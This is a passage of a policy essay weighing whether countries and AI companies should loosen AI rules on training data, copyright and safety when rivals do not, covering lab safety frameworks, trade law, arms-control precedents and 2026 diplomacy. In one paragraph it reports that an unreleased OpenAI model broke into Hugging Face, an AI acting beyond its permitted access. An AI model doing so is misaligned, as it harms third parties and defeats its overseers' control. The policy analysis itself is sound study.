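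The threat to move training abroad is even weaker for limits on topics. A rule about what a chatbot may tell people in France applies to its conversations with them, so a developer can't avoid the rule by training the model in Singapore.

### Who benefits from the argument

OpenAI was already facing copyright suits when it told the White House that losing fair use would mean losing the AI race. Mowshowitz quotes another critic, Alexander Doria, who thought OpenAI wanted fair use reinforced because its new products compete directly with journalists and other writers. Mowshowitz also reports that John Pressman defended the company, arguing that the administration had asked how America could get ahead and stay ahead, so it was hardly surprising that OpenAI answered in those terms and asked for what it wanted.

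Some advocates have less obvious interests. Hwang is general counsel of Substack, a platform that makes its money from writers. The publishers on the other side also have an interest, since they want licence fees, and a motive doesn't make a claim false. But a motive matters more when a company is the only source for a number, or asserts something without one. Lehane's prediction that the race would be over needs outside evidence because it comes from the party that stands to gain if officials believe it. The claim that Chinese developers use pirated books requires less trust because DeepSeek itself said so.

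### When the rival is another company

AI companies reason similarly about the safety policies they set themselves, though their rivals may be in the same country.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires for models with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI may relax these safeguards if another leading developer releases a model with such an ability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also disclose the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

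Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, focusing on the sentence in which OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the conditions immediately after that sentence. Under them, two companies with this clause can't keep lowering their requirements in response to each other indefinitely, because neither may go below the other. But the clause does let a company lower its requirements to just above those of its least careful rival, and a single careless release could give every other developer the same excuse. Each could argue, perhaps correctly, that it was adding only a little to a risk that was already high.

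Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by Firstpost that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that if one careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The last step of the argument about countries is the same, except that it concerns national values rather than safety.

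The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Some stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop most states from stealing a model, are only recommendations.

Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models, if necessary, when it is clearly ahead of everyone else or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither commitment applies if a close rival is careless, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. It also promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar.

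Anthropic's old policy was also conditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the first version. It originally covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version extended it to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund note that it hasn't lowered any safeguard already in place, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

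OpenAI, by contrast, has recently tightened its own restrictions. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes another model, Astra, as the first to reach the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI accepted the delays and overhead without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which counts against the view that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible.

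### Where would it stop?

Mowshowitz objects that every industry would like to argue that the rules it faces help foreign competitors and should therefore be repealed. A carmaker could make this argument about crash tests, and an AI developer could make it about medical privacy as easily as about copyright.

The best reply is that the argument justifies lifting a restriction only if the restriction makes models substantially worse, so if leaving out medical records barely affects a model, the records stay private. Advocates also support some limits. Levine wants Congress to declare training on public data fair use, but he also wants a federal standards agency to build an opt-out for creators who object. On 13 March 2025, the date of Levine's article, Lehane told the White House that the EU's opt-out was one of the handicaps from which China benefits.

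So the advocates differ on how far to go in removing restrictions, and neither Levine nor Lehane says how much of a disadvantage a restriction must create before it has to be removed. Some would add that AI, unlike cars, may decide which country dominates the world. That makes the problem worse because, as in the two-state example, a large enough prize makes even a small handicap worth removing.

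### Not every restriction costs the same

Mowshowitz also thinks it absurd to say that losing some percentage of training data would end the race, because each additional improvement takes far more data than the last. According to a version of this rule in Lehane's own submission, a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each doubling of resources therefore adds about the same amount of intelligence.

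If we apply that rule to data alone, a developer that loses 10% of its data gives up about 15% of the benefit of one doubling. With datasets doubling every seven months, that is a minor setback of about one month. Losing half the data would set the developer back a full doubling, or seven months, which could erase a narrow lead. This calculation is rough, but it shows how much the delay depends on the share of data a regulation removes.

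Advocates can reasonably reply that the calculation treats all text as equally useful, while a rule that removes books and newspapers may remove some of the best text. Once a developer has used everything public, it also can't make up for lost text by collecting more. And several small burdens can add up to a large one. Mowshowitz himself accepts that China's ability to get around American restrictions is a real advantage, and that it could be critical if the United States regulated as heavily as the EU.

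Some restrictions may even help the country that adopts them. Lehane, who made the best-known case for matching China, now thinks some restrictions are necessary for American leadership. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety rules and argues that a technical lead will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to use it. He also endorses four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. He still warns against driving innovation overseas and doesn't withdraw anything he said about copyright.

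## The case for keeping restrictions whatever rivals do

Some defenders of restraint accept that states are racing and dispute only that looser rules help them win. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, takes this approach in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. A government that makes the "Regulation Sacrifice" treats each extra month of speed as worth more to national security than any risk that oversight could remove. It means to win first and write the rules afterwards. Abiri argues that this is sensible only if three assumptions all hold:

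1. A burst of speed gives a country a lead that rivals can't quickly erase.
2. Rules slow developers down enough to matter in the race.
3. Getting there first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly supervised development takes away.

Abiri is writing about safety oversight, such as licensing and mandatory testing, so the argument doesn't automatically extend to copyright or privacy.

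### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence against the first assumption comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The top American model led the top Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted about twelve times as much private investment.

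The gap has since reopened a little. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of a later edition of the index Abiri used, puts the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. But these percentages mean little, because Arena rates models the way chess federations rate players, and only the difference between two ratings matters. Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449. By the usual chess formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time.

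Other tests from late 2026 disagree about the size of the gap between Chinese and American models. In October, DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for the best American one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap was wider partly because the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

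Estimates of the delay in months are more useful. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. However, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the Artificial Analysis index showed the gap holding steady. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of three to six months for September and says the gap may since have grown to nine.

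Abiri is right that rivals match any given model within months, but American developers have stayed ahead for years because they keep improving their models while others catch up. Advocates of looser rules could be content with that kind of lead. The value of a seven-month lead depends on what a country can do in that time, and Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive strategic benefits.

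People have also used the American lead to argue for regulation. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, written when China had no close equivalent of ChatGPT, argued that the United States was far enough ahead to set up guardrails even if they slowed innovation. That argument has weakened as the gap has shrunk, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still argues that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead.

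In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, a country that waits for a comfortable lead before restraining itself may never do so.

### How rivals catch up

Abiri gives several reasons why a lead in AI is hard to keep. Researchers publish their methods, and when they change jobs they take general know-how that trade-secret law doesn't cover. Developers openly released about two-thirds of 2023's foundation models. The price of running a model also fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (fragments of words) in about two years, so a latecomer needs far less money than the pioneer did.

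A rival can also use distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival gets part of the benefit of the original developer's work without paying for the experiments behind it. The stronger model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for this, and leading developers now make that reasoning harder to see.

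In February 2026, OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek had used distillation without authorisation, according to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026). Disney separately accused ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, of training a model on copyrighted Disney characters. In September, the FBI and two other American security agencies made a broader accusation against Chinese developers, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

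OpenAI has an interest in attributing DeepSeek's success to copying. Its complaint also resembles the one authors make about OpenAI, that a company used their work without permission to build a competing product.

Distillation probably doesn't transfer all of a model's abilities. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world for general ability when it came out in July. But British and American government testers found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

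Leaks can help a restrained country too. If copyright law holds its developers back, they can still read foreign research and build on foreign open-weight models. The American coding company Cursor has built a model on top of a Chinese one. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. A country that relied entirely on downloading models would therefore be a few months behind, provided that somebody kept releasing strong ones and the country had enough chips to run them. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

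Using foreign models to catch up can undermine a restriction on training data. Suppose a German company may not train on pirated novels, so it downloads a foreign model that was trained on them. The company stays competitive, but the novelists get nothing. To prevent this, a country would have to apply its copyright rules to imported models too, and then its developers could no longer use those models to catch up.

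### Whether rules slow developers down

Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) on Europe, the usual example of regulation holding technology back. Bradford thinks it too simple to blame Europe's lag behind the United States on its privacy and competition laws. She attributes far more of it to fragmented and shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Repealing a privacy law would do little for an engineer who can't raise money for a risky start-up or can't get a visa.

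Bradford accepts that such laws have drawbacks, especially for small companies. Her argument gives governments a reason to fix other problems first, but only experiments on models can show how much a particular limit on training data reduces their performance.

Much of Abiri's other evidence compares good regulation with worse regulation. Britain's financial regulator authorised companies 40% faster if they had tested their products under its supervision. The median time for an American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that regulators can work faster, but not that developers would be slower without regulators. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI.

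One of Abiri's Chinese examples even supports the opposing view. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment. That is nearly as long as the average American lead. Once the authorities had standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks. How much a rule holds developers back can therefore depend heavily on how a government administers it, and a slow approval process could erase most of a country's lead even if the rule behind it was sound.

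Environmental law provides a longer record. In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that partly, or even more than fully, offset the cost of compliance. A factory that has to cut its waste may find it was throwing away valuable material. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the evidence in 2017 and concluded, more modestly, that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technology.

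To justify keeping a protection, a country need only show that it does little competitive harm. Abiri goes further and credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with setting off the electric car revolution, including the rise of Tesla.

The comparison with AI has weaknesses. California's mandate covered foreign carmakers that sold cars there, so local companies didn't face exempt rivals at home. A rule on training may bind only developers that train in the country. The mandate also created demand for a new product, whereas a data rule restricts an input. Such a rule might push developers to find ways to train models on less text, but rivals could copy the technique and use it with as much text as they liked. A small average effect on ordinary manufacturers may also be a poor guide to an industry in which a few months might decide who leads.

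### Whether winning makes a country safer

Abiri disputes the third assumption, arguing that fast, unsupervised development creates its own dangers, starting with propaganda and cyberattacks, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody controls.

The argument for acting alone is strongest in the case of propaganda. The usual proposals include labels that record where a video came from, disclosure of how social media feeds rank posts, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. These rules apply to platforms at home, so they can reduce the damage from a fake no matter which country's model produced it.

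Biological weapons are harder for one country to guard against. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison. Abiri concedes that countries acting alone probably can't contain dangers like this, and calls for coordination. This part of the article therefore supports agreements more than it supports keeping restrictions whatever rivals do.

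A leader's restraint may still delay the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on one set of hacking tasks as the best models released four months earlier. Barry gives a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.2's successor in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Dangerous abilities evidently spread about as fast as harmless ones, but safeguards don't always spread with them. The government testers found that Kimi K3 helped with hacking without resistance. If rivals copy a leader's abilities but not its safeguards, a leader that speeds up also makes unguarded models arrive sooner.

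These arguments do little to support copyright limits on training data. Training on pirated books makes a biological attack more likely only by making models more capable in general. Abiri's third objection therefore applies mainly to rules on dangerous topics, and the case for keeping copyright has to rest on its low cost or on authors' rights.

### Rights as part of what the competition is for

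A restriction may be worth keeping for its own sake even if it puts a country's developers at a disadvantage. People who favour racing often say that democracies must win because of their values. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that AI should be developed "with democratic values in mind", in testimony that Abiri cites. Those values plausibly include a patient's control over medical records, a writer's say in how others use a book, and everyone's freedom to ask political questions, so a government that abandons them to win gives up part of what it was competing for.

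In a stricter version of this argument, a government may not trade away some people's rights for a general advantage. A national lead doesn't compensate a patient whose records went into a model. Most people who think this way still allow exceptions in an emergency, but competition with no agreed end could make the emergency permanent. A government also couldn't easily restore the right once developers had trained models on the records.

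The argument is strong for privacy but weaker for copyright, at least in the United States, where the Constitution authorises copyright as a means of promoting progress. Someone who thinks unlicensed training promotes progress can appeal to the same purpose. Fair use also protects speech, because it lets critics and scholars quote without permission.

Free expression gives a democracy reason not to copy China's political censorship, whatever advantage censorship might bring. The same principle also counts against some restrictions at home. A rule that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent limits what people can learn, so its defenders have to justify it by the harm it prevents.

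The most serious objection to keeping restrictions is the last step of the case for matching rivals. If the countries that protect privacy and free speech lose the competition, an authoritarian state could dominate the world through AI and override those rights everywhere. Someone who cares about these rights might therefore accept losing one of them temporarily to avoid losing them all permanently.

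That reply works only if losing the lead in AI also means losing the power to protect rights at home. The EU's experience suggests that it needn't. European developers don't lead in AI, yet the EU enforces its data protection law against the American companies that do. But those companies come from an allied country, and falling behind a hostile power could be much worse.

Repeal is also certain to remove the protection, while keeping the rule only raises the chance of defeat. As in the two-state example, the choice depends on how much the rule raises that chance and how bad defeat would be. Those who want repeal have to show that the particular rule causes a delay long enough to change who leads, and that a hostile leader would threaten the right it protects.

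Those who want to keep the rule have to show that it still protects people when rivals ignore it, and say how much delay they would accept. Anyone who would accept a delay of any length must explain how the right it protects would survive if the country lost the competition.

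## The case for restraint by agreement

A country that would lose its lead by adopting a limit alone may lose nothing if its rivals adopt the same limit. Supporters of agreement accept that restraint can set a country back, but they think most of the harm comes from acting alone. They want governments to practise conditional restraint and to negotiate until rivals join in.

This position depends on the rival more than the other two do. A country can lift or keep its copyright rules on its own, but to agree on common rules with China, it needs a Chinese government that wants the same rules or will accept them in exchange for something else. It also needs a way to tell whether Chinese developers comply.

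### What makes cooperation likely

Writing from OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when competing AI companies would still take proper care. Their reasoning concerns companies, but the game they use fits states as well. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worthwhile if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

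Here a is the player's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive with more trust (higher p), a larger shared gain (higher a), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (higher b), a smaller gain from defecting alone (lower c), and a worse result when both defect (lower d).

In the two-state example, a is 50, b is 30, c is 60 and d is 40. Loosening beats keeping the rule by 10 at every value of p, so a state gains by loosening even if it is certain that the other will keep its rule. Suppose the two states sign a trade agreement under which a state that loosens alone loses sales worth 15. That lowers c to 45, and a state then does better by keeping its rule if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above two-thirds. If the agreement also compensates a state that keeps its rule alone,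 raising b to 35, the threshold falls to one-half.

Askell and colleagues add that trust tends to reinforce itself. When one company visibly trusts another more, the other has a reason to trust it more in return, and distrust spreads the same way.

They also expect close competition to make agreement harder, because each side gains most from breaking a promise when the other is just behind. This problem applies to the United States and China, whose best models are months apart. The fifth condition is easier to meet for a shared danger, such as an engineered pathogen, than for authors' rights.

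Two industry schemes that Askell and colleagues cite suggest that promises need enforcement. American nuclear plant operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. States have no regulator above them, so they have to penalise one another by other means, usually through trade.

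### Four ways that rules can settle

Competitors can end up under the same rule without a treaty. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, model the process as a series of moves. A government regulates conduct at home. Companies comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still selling to the same customers. The government then either accepts this or extends its rule beyond its borders, and other governments respond. The result depends mainly on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose by making a different product for each country.

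| Outcome | How it comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local regimes | Governments tolerate differences, and companies can adapt cheaply | Consumer protection in the US and Europe |
| Harmonisation | Governments and companies find the differences too costly | Coordination of competition law |
| One side's rules prevail | Companies adopt a big market's strict rule everywhere | Apple's switch to USB-C chargers after an EU law |
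| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China |

Data rules and topic rules could easily belong in different rows. A data rule affects pretraining, so it creates pressure for a single standard, while companies can often meet a topic rule with a local filter.

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules as a whole to fragment, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments increasingly treat AI as a national security issue. They think the United States and Europe might align some of their rules, partly to isolate China. Such an agreement would leave the main rivalry unchanged. They think broad harmonisation would require countries to agree on something much larger, such as that AI threatens humanity and needs safeguards like those on nuclear weapons.

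Harmonisation can also mean that everyone adopts the looser rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, wants other countries to adopt text and data mining exceptions or something comparable. Its *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations for Global AI Leadership* (2026) argues that this would reduce legal friction and help American companies sell their tools abroad. It would end the regulatory asymmetry, as a common licensing duty would, but authors would bear the cost. Copyright reforms may already be heading somewhere in between, a trend that *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training* (Sag and Yu, 2025) calls a race to the middle.

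### Market access instead of a treaty

A government with a large market can achieve part of what a treaty would by making its rule a condition of sale. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' opt-outs. If EU copyright law applies to training done abroad, an American developer that offers a model in the EU faces the same copyright rule there as a French one.

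It is unclear whether developers can avoid a country's copyright rules by training their models elsewhere. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, identifies the mismatch between copyright law, which usually stops at the border, and the AI Act, which doesn't, as one of the most prominent uncertainties in the law. The legal scholar Anupam Chander, quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, asks whether a company could train a model where unlicensed training is legal and then deploy it elsewhere "without incurring liability there". His report *Global Copyright Risks for AI Training* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) compares the EU, the United States, Japan and China. All four accept some exception for training in principle, but on different conditions, and Chander finds the legal risk in the United States surprisingly high. Rättzén (2025), in *Location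 Is All You Need*, also finds considerable divergence. The more the conditions differ, the more a developer can gain by choosing where to train.

Google has already done something similar with books. Lancieri and colleagues describe how it scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use. Europeans could use the service, but the scanning that might have infringed European copyright took place outside Europe. American courts accepted the fair use defence, and Google avoided liability in the EU.

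Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. If it doesn't, a policy of complying with that law may require little of a developer that trains its models in Texas.

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 460 to 71 for a resolution proposing that EU copyright law apply to every generative AI system on the European market, wherever the developer trained it. Developers would have to pay for the works they used, and courts would presume that any developer that failed to meet transparency requirements had infringed copyright, unless it proved otherwise. Wolters Kluwer's *From TRIPS to Training Data* notes that the resolution isn't binding and suggests that other countries might challenge such a law at the World Trade Organization (WTO) as discrimination against foreign developers. Discrimination would be hard to show, however,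 because European developers would face the same duties.

Britain faces a similar choice. Shemtov, in *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, argues that it should not extend its rules to models trained overseas.

Even a legally sound condition of sale has limits. A company can decline to sell, as Apple and Meta did when they withheld some of their AI models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. A developer that needs no European customers, such as one building models for the Chinese army, can ignore the condition. Conditions on market access make competition within Europe more equal, but they do much less to ease the fear that a rival state will pull ahead.

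### What copyright treaties already require

Governments that want a shared limit on training data can build on existing copyright treaties. The Berne Convention of 1886 obliges its members to protect foreign authors. The WTO's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property incorporates most of Berne and lets one government bring a case against another for breaking it. The WTO has 166 members, including the United States, China, Japan and the EU.

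TRIPS also limits how far a country may loosen its copyright law. An exception has to pass a three-step test:

1. It must be confined to "certain special cases".
2. It must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work.
3. It must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the rights holder.

An exception that fails any step breaches the agreement. Wolters Kluwer applies the test to AI. Japan lets developers train on protected works without consent or an opt-out, provided the use doesn't involve enjoying what the works express. If read broadly, this exception is hard to describe as a special case. The second step may be even harder to pass, because a WTO panel in 2000 interpreted "normal exploitation" to include uses that could plausibly become important to the owner later. Licensing books to AI developers is arguably such a use, and a model that writes competing novels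 may also damage the market for the originals.

No WTO panel has yet ruled on AI training, and the 2000 decision concerned an American exception for music played in shops and bars. A country that lost a case over AI could reasonably argue that nobody had AI in mind when the test was drafted. Still, a government that abolished copyright for AI training would risk breaking a promise it has already made, a risk that most rules on what a chatbot may discuss do not carry.

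### The case about banned books

In April 2007 the United States filed a WTO complaint about several parts of Chinese law, including Article 4 of the Copyright Law, which denied protection to works whose publication or distribution was illegal. If the authorities banned a book, its author could no longer enforce copyright in it.

China relied on a clause in the Berne Convention that preserves each government's power to control or prohibit the circulation of any work. It also argued that copyright in a banned work is a "legal and material nullity", since nobody may sell the work. The panel's report, the WTO's *China – Measures Affecting the Protection and Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (2009), accepted that the clause permits censorship but rejected the rest of China's defence. Copyright includes the right to stop others from copying, and China couldn't explain why banning a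 book should take that right away from its author. The panel therefore found that the law broke China's treaty obligations. It stressed that the ruling did not affect China's right to review content, which the United States hadn't challenged.

The WTO adopted the ruling in March 2009, according to the US Trade Representative's statement *World Trade Organization Adopts Panel Report in China* (2009). Neither side appealed. In February 2010 China amended the law, and in March it told the WTO that it had met its obligations. The United States did not immediately agree and asked for copies of the changes, Mara reported in *China Tells WTO* (2010).

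Yu (2023), in *Two Decades of TRIPS in China*, calls the result a "paper victory". China deleted the offending sentence and added one putting publication and distribution under state supervision. Writers of banned books gained copyright but still couldn't sell those books in China. The panel also rejected the American complaint that China's threshold for prosecuting pirates was too high, because the United States hadn't shown what counted as commercial-scale piracy in the Chinese market.

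The formal victory may matter a little more now that developers train on books. If Chinese law treats unlicensed training as infringement, the author of a banned novel has at least a formal basis for objecting when a Chinese company copies it. But the case shows that a treaty can change a statute without changing what people can read. It also took almost three years from the complaint to the amended law, long enough for the datasets behind leading models to double five times at the growth rate Hwang and Levine cite. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases, which let losing governments stall a ruling by appealing.

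Trade pressure has sometimes worked faster. In March 2018 the United States brought a second case, over rules that it said forced foreign companies to hand technology to Chinese partners. It was also fighting a tariff war with China. A year later, before any ruling, China replaced or amended the disputed rules. It then signed a trade agreement with more than 40 provisions on intellectual property and technology transfer. Yu doubts the United States would have won the case. A government needs this kind of bargain when its rival doesn't share its concern.

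China made many of its other reforms for its own reasons. According to Yu, the government began to strengthen patents and copyright in the mid-2000s because it wanted an economy based on innovation. By that account, Beijing is more likely to protect training data once Chinese companies and authors own a lot of it themselves.

### The precedent of biological weapons

A country could restrain itself first and hope that its rival follows. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His government kept only defensive research.

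The United States gave up little with this decision, because the weapons were unpredictable and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Some advisers also feared that American research would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The loss from being let down, in the terms used by Askell and colleagues, was small.

The gesture seemed to work diplomatically. The Soviet Union had insisted on negotiating about biological and chemical weapons together, but dropped this demand in 1971. It then signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons.

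The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine producer but did much of the weapons work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992.

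The convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Without inspections, the Soviets also couldn't confirm American restraint. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and had assumed that the American programme was continuing in secret.

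So the American example helped to produce a treaty that didn't restrain the Soviet Union. This counts against expecting reciprocity when neither side can see what the other is doing. It doesn't show that Nixon was wrong, since the United States could do without the weapons it gave up and would probably have gained little by keeping them. A government could follow his example most safely by adopting a limit on AI that barely affects its models. It would need better evidence of what its rival was doing before it accepted a limit that seriously weakened them.

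### The diplomacy of 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Trump prefers that term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

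An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular meetings might build some trust, but neither limits what developers do. Trump ruled out a slowdown as the summit ended, telling reporters that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to share technology with China. On this view, the leading country has nothing to gain from conditional restraint.

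The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said that the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

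Other initiatives had more participants but no firmer limits. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

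None of these announcements restricts training data or the subjects a chatbot may discuss. The Paris Call comes closest, because outside testers could check whether a model gives dangerous instructions and warn others if it does. Most complaints about unequal rules concern copyright and privacy, which the reported agreements did not cover.

### Agreements between companies

Developers could try to agree among themselves, but competition law may be an obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive had said that safety work did not need to wait for one (*Lawsuit says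 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The subscribers' complaint has some logic. Customers benefit when companies compete on price or quality, so an agreement to release weaker products more slowly could harm them. Askell and colleagues distinguish agreeing on a minimum level of safety from agreeing not to compete. That distinction is easy to apply to a promise to filter out weapons-related biology, but much harder to apply to a promise to slow down, which restricts the product itself.

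A law avoids most of this trouble, because companies that obey the same statute aren't colluding. That is one reason to prefer agreements between governments. Another is that such agreements can bind a developer that would rather not join.

### Checking what a rival has done

An agreement on training data would be unusually hard to check. A trained model doesn't contain a list of the texts its developer used. Inspectors could ask it to continue passages from protected books, as the authors' expert did with OpenAI's models, but this can only show that a book was probably in the data. A model trained on a novel may be unable to recite it, or its developer may have added a filter that blocks the recitation.

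Inspectors would do better with the dataset itself, but they would still need proof that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. Few developers would willingly show their datasets to a rival country's officials, since many treat them as trade secrets. The European Parliament's proposal deals with part of the problem by requiring developers to prove that they complied, but a court can enforce that requirement only against a company with sales or assets within its reach.

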